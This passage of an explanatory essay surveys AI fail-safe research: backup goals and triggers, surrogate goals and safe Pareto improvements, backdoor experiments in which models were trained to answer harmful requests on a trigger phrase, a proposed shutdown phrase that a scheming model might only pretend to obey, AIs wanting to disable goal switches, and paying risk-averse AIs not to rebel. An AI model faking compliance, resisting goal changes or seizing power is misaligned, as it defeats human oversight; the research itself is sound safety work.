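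The trigger can also have the same flaw as the primary goal. If failures are independent and the trigger misses a fifth of flawed primary goals, then in 10.8% of all cases the primary goal is flawed and the backup doesn't prevent the bad outcome. A trigger that used the same definition of suffering as U₁ might miss most of the flawed goals. Separate teams could write the two goals and the trigger, using different definitions and test cases, but teams that learned from the same textbooks may still make the same mistakes.

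Other faults lie outside the AI's goals. Gloor's "black swans" include AIs with bad priors (the probabilities an AI assigns before seeing any evidence), a bad ontology (its account of what kinds of things exist) or a bad decision theory. These faults remain when U₂ replaces U₁. An AI that wrongly believes its worker programs can't suffer will keep running them even if its new goal is to reduce suffering. People or a monitor with a better model of the world might detect the problem, but changing the goal wouldn't correct it. Cutting the power from outside doesn't depend on the AI's beliefs or decision theory, so it may be the better fail-safe for these faults, as long as people can still reach everything the AI has built.

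## How fail-safe work developed at FRI and CLR, and what applies to trained models

Oesterheld's paper on backup utility functions seems to have had no sequel. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists selected publications and talks up to 2019, and no item after October 2016 has backup goals in its title. Oesterheld's talk at a research retreat in May 2019 was about surrogate goals, which protect an AI from threats. He had also proposed that idea at FRI in 2016, and the institute continued researching it for longer than backup goals.

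### Worst-case safety without a failure

A surrogate goal can prevent terrible suffering without being a fail-safe measure. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Tobias Baumann uses "worst-case AI safety" for technical work that makes s-risks less likely. Fail-safe measures improve the outcome if an AI's makers fail to give it the values they wanted. Suppose they succeed, and a rival then threatens to torture people unless the AI hands over its resources. A surrogate goal could protect those people even though alignment hasn't failed. A backup utility function would be useless here because the AI already has the values its makers wanted.

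Fail-safe measures could also help people whose main concern is ordinary alignment, but Baumann thinks the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem limits how much they would help. If the makers forbid one harmful plan, a capable AI may find the closest plan they forgot to forbid. For example, an AI that mustn't create suffering humans might create suffering creatures that fall just outside its definition of a human.

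Like Gloor, Baumann expects avoiding specific bad outcomes to be somewhat easier than achieving full alignment. He adds that the hardest part may be getting any reliable guarantee about how an advanced AI will behave. If so, a modest goal would save the makers less work than it seems, because they would need that guarantee for the backup too.

Gloor lost confidence in much of his 2016 report. In a comment on Baumann's introduction, he called most of the report's ideas inapplicable and far too "clumsy" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment. He didn't single out backup goals, so he may have thought better of them than of the rest, but he left them off his new list of favourites. That list included research on bargaining and threats, surrogate goals, and ways to use an AI for a decisive task without fully specifying human values.

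### Surrogate goals

Oesterheld's 2016 work on surrogate goals remained unpublished, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Baumann coined the term the following year in a blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. In the post's example, Alice worries that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She makes herself care even more about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across than about staying alive. Bob now does better by threatening to create the sphere. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, nobody dies.

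People can't easily change their goals like this, but an AI's makers might be able to give it such a goal from the start. Suppose a rival demands 10 units of resources from an AI. If the AI refuses, the rival can either harm people, in which case the makers lose 1,000 units and the rival loses 5, or make the sphere, in which case the makers lose nothing and the rival loses 4. If the AI refuses one demand in ten, the makers lose an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 109 units when the rival threatens people, but only 9 when it threatens to make the sphere. The rival's average gain is slightly higher with the sphere, at 8.6 units instead of 8.5. Both sides also do better with the sphere at any other refusal rate above zero.

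Because of that last property, the surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI). A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and it is "safe" if this holds however the parties would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published a formal theory of SPIs in 2021. Roughly, an SPI is a rule f that replaces each combination of strategies p that the parties might have used with another combination, f(p), so that everyone does at least as well under f(p) as under p.

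The example assumes that the AI gives in to both kinds of threat equally often. Anthony DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, calls this property "concession equivalence", with an adjustment for what the rival would give up to carry out each threat. If the AI gave in less readily to threats against the sphere, the rival might go back to threatening people. If it gave in more readily, the makers would lose more resources and threats would become more profitable.

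The protection can also make someone bargain more aggressively, much as insurance can make people careless. An AI that expects any conflict to be harmless might demand 60% of a contested resource, even though it would demand only 50% if it knew its rival would reject the SPI. If the rival rejects it, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. DiGiovanni considers it an open question how to rule this out.

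Oesterheld has also raised a more theoretical question, which is why the parties should choose an SPI at all. An SPI improves on the strategies in P, but the parties might do better still with a strategy outside P. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, try to answer this with SPIs that work for any original strategies. Under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each would choose to take part, and none would end up worse off than if it had given in completely. Finding an SPI may still be difficult, since even deciding whether one exists can be computationally hard, as Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) show in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*.

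### A dormant goal and a backup

Baumann also describes a dormant surrogate goal, which the AI adopts only when someone threatens it. If S is the surrogate goal, the AI maximises U₁ until it detects a threat and U₁ + S afterwards. Like a backup, this depends on reliable detection, and threats are difficult to tell from offers to trade. A supplier who tells an AI to pay more or lose its fuel deliveries might be extorting it or negotiating a price.

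Mistakes seem to do less harm with the dormant goal than with a backup, where a false alarm from the trigger can mean losing an entire good future. If the AI misses a threat, the rival can still target what the AI originally valued, as it could have without a surrogate goal. If the AI mistakes a trade for a threat, it starts to care about platinum spheres that nobody is making, and it may also handle the negotiation badly.

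An AI that maximises U₁ should also want to keep the surrogate goal mechanism, because the mechanism protects what U₁ values, whereas it may want to disable a switch that would replace U₁. Once S is active, however, the AI may want to delete it, for the reason Yudkowsky gave about W. Baumann thinks the makers could prevent this by having the AI value keeping its modified goals, or by using a decision theory in which it follows the best overall policy rather than reconsidering at each step.

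Unlike a backup, a surrogate goal works only if the rival knows about it and believes it is real. A rival that hasn't heard of it will threaten people as before. Baumann notes that the AI has an incentive to keep quiet about a surrogate goal once it has one, so announcing the change beforehand is easier.

The two ideas could work together. A backup that aims to reduce suffering invites threats, as Sotala and Gloor warned about fallback goals. Its makers could add a surrogate goal to deflect those threats. The surrogate goal would be part of a fail-safe measure even by Baumann's definition, because it would protect people after the primary goal had failed. The makers would have to add it before rivals learned that the backup had taken over.

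### What CLR works on now

CLR's current research on SPIs follows DiGiovanni's April 2026 agenda. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but worries that early AIs or their developers could rule them out by mistake. For example, a company might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The company could add an exception that lets the AI adopt a surrogate goal when it can't consult people. The rule would need a similar exception for a backup that the AI has to adopt by itself.

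Under this agenda, CLR plans to test whether current models endorse commitments that rule out SPIs, or misunderstand SPIs when someone explains them. It wants to work out when agents would agree to an SPI, and then argue in writing that AI companies should keep the option open. It is also preparing to hand some of the research to AI assistants, partly by building a benchmark that measures how well they reason about SPIs. When CLR announced an introductory course on the subject in 2026, it estimated that the whole field had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time researchers.

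CLR's other research stream studies the "personas" of language models, meaning bundles of traits that tend to occur together. Researchers want to know how traits such as spitefulness and sadism emerge and how to steer them. According to CLR's *Summer Update 2026*, they recently decided to concentrate on malevolent personas. A misaligned AI would be a milder failure without spite. This work therefore shares the aim of a backup goal, but it doesn't give the AI a second goal. CLR lists no project on backup goals in either stream and no longer appears to work on them as such.

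### Plan B for a language model

Gloor's formula assumes that an AI's makers can write U₁ and U₂ separately and put a switch between them. The developers of a language model instead adjust billions of numbers until the model gives the kinds of answers they want. The finished model has no line that states its goal, so they cannot swap one goal for another. But they can try to train it to do less harm if the rest of its training fails.

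In CLR's Plan B project, Stastny investigated whether developers could improve a misaligned model's behaviour even if they couldn't align it. To create a misaligned model, he used a backdoor, a phrase that makes the model misbehave. Earlier research on "sleeper agents" had found that standard safety training often fails to remove such a backdoor when the training data never include the phrase.

In an early experiment, Stastny trained GPT-3.5 to answer "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever it saw the trigger phrase. He then trained it, without the phrase, to answer ordinary requests in lowercase. In some versions of the experiment, this destroyed the backdoor. But in a version where the model first reasoned in writing, the training only changed how it misbehaved. It still meowed every time, but about half the time in lowercase, which it had never done before. The training also left the model answering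 ordinary requests in lowercase, which would be annoying in a real product.

The main experiment dealt with more serious behaviour. Stastny first trained models to answer harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, when they saw the phrase, and to refuse them otherwise. He then trained them without the phrase on pairs of answers, ranking refusals above any instructions and useless instructions above useful ones. He also included harmless requests with helpful answers to keep the models from becoming useless in general. Each stage used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples, and the models ranged from 8 billion to 32 billion parameters.

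Before the second stage, another language model rated the harmful answers about 7.5 out of 10 for usefulness. Standard safety training, which only taught the models to refuse, barely changed this score. With Plan B, the models still often complied when they saw the phrase, but far fewer of their answers were highly harmful, although some still were. A listener at Stastny's talk estimated from the graphs that about 60% to 80% of answers were useless, depending on the experiment. The method also helped against some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and had no large effect on two standard tests of general ability.

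The improvement could have come just from confusing the models. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested checking this by ranking a refusal in English above a refusal in German, and both above useful instructions. At first, the German refusals destroyed much of the backdoor, apparently because they were so unlike what the models would normally write. When Stastny replaced his stock refusal sentence with more natural ones, the effect shrank and Plan B did better. The comparison method mainly made models refuse more often, while Plan B made their answers less useful.

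Plan B also made the models refuse harmful requests less often overall, because they sometimes learned to prefer giving useless instructions over refusing. The extra answers were almost never useful, but Stastny said he would want a lab to test the method thoroughly before adopting it.

### Why not align the model outright?

Stastny suggests that some parts of a model's goal may be easier to change than others, so developers might be able to make a misaligned model behave better even if they could not align it completely. If a model behaves well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal later, it would behave equally well whether that goal was to make paperclips or to make paperclips and hurt people. Training may therefore not favour either goal. The model may also use some of the same internal machinery for its hidden goal and its good behaviour, in which case developers could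 change the hidden goal through the shared machinery.

The experiments give this answer some support. The first stage had taught the models to comply whenever they saw the phrase, which was hard to undo, but it had not trained them much to consider how useful their instructions were, and that was easier to change. But Stastny was sympathetic to the view that Plan B is an incomplete alignment method. If so, a gentler ranking might make it easier to lead a model towards refusing. He also expected that repeating the two stages many times would produce models that resisted Plan B.

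That last point matters because a real misaligned AI might care a great deal about the traits its developers wanted to change. The experiments concerned the usefulness of written answers, not long-term goals, and Stastny had no follow-up planned when he presented them. Simko, Pandey and colleagues have since pursued a similar aim in *Training with Honeypots* (2026). They trained models using answers that automated judges often flag as harmful but that have little practical use, and found that harmful failures became less frequent and less serious.

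In both projects, models learn to prefer one kind of failure to another instead of being given a backup goal. This preference is always present, so no trigger has to detect the failure. That avoids the hardest part of Gloor's scheme, but it also explains why Plan B affected ordinary refusals.

The backdoor itself comes closer to a backup. Developers could train a model to pursue its usual task until it saw a secret phrase, then finish safely and stop. A separate monitor could send the phrase when it found a problem. This would reproduce Gloor's switch in a trained model. But a scheming model might recognise the phrase and only pretend to comply, and later training might accidentally erase the switch. Stastny had to work hard to keep his backdoors from disappearing.

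### Choosing a better misaligned AI

Lukas Finnveden makes a broader case for backup plans in *Backup Plans & Cooperative AI*, which Stastny recommends. If people fail to align a powerful AI, it still matters which misaligned AI they get. Researchers could therefore look for traits that would make such an AI less bad and find out which of those traits training can influence.

The possibilities Stastny mentions include a lack of spite, a willingness to cooperate with other agents, and a decision theory that supports such cooperation. Most of them would change how an AI pursues its goal rather than replace the goal. One exception, which he credits to Nick Bostrom, is for the AI to aim for an average of what it thinks distant civilisations want. This could serve as a backup goal if the AI adopted it only after its primary goal had failed.

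The main difficulty is knowing which traits to choose. Stastny says he is very uncertain about this, and a mistake could make matters worse. For example, an AI that is good at making deals might cooperate with other AIs at people's expense. Removing spite looks like the safest choice, because few plausible views of the future favour an AI that wants to hurt others.

### Paying an AI not to rebel

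Risk aversion is another trait that might limit the damage from a misaligned AI. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Thornley and MacAskill, recommends it as an extra safeguard alongside ordinary alignment. The aim is to make a misaligned AI prefer a small but likely payment to a risky attempt to take over the world.

In their main example, an AI with w dollars has a utility of

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

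This gives 0 for no money, about 0.63 for $100 and about 0.98 for $394, and never exceeds 1 even if the AI gains the whole universe. Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success and would leave it with nothing if it failed. Its expected utility from rebelling is then about 0.5. If it thinks people are 51% likely to keep a promise to pay it $394, its expected utility from cooperating is about 0.51 × 0.98, which is slightly higher before rounding. With the same odds, an AI whose utility rose in proportion to its resources would want about 98% of the universe in return for cooperating.

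Spread over time, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. Forethought suggests paying much more, in case developers have misjudged the AI's attitude to risk or its trust in them. For an AI with a risk coefficient 10,000 times smaller, the payment would be about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be a good price for a very capable AI's work.

The arrangement fails if the AI is more confident of winning than of being paid. An AI that gives its rebellion a 99% chance of success and the payment a 95% chance would rebel whatever the sum, because no payment is worth more than 1 to it. Forethought accepts this limit but expects weaker AIs to come first. Developers could pay these weaker AIs to reveal their misalignment and help align their more powerful successors. This seems reasonable if the weaker AIs are capable enough to help and developers use the time they gain. Caution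 learned from choices about small sums also may not carry over to a real chance of taking over the world.

Risk aversion makes an AI less likely to seize power but doesn't change its other aims, so it is not a backup goal. If a sign error made a risk-averse AI maximise −V, it would be just as dangerous after a successful rebellion as an AI without risk aversion. It might even spend its wages on causing suffering, so developers would have to vet its purchases, which Forethought proposes anyway.
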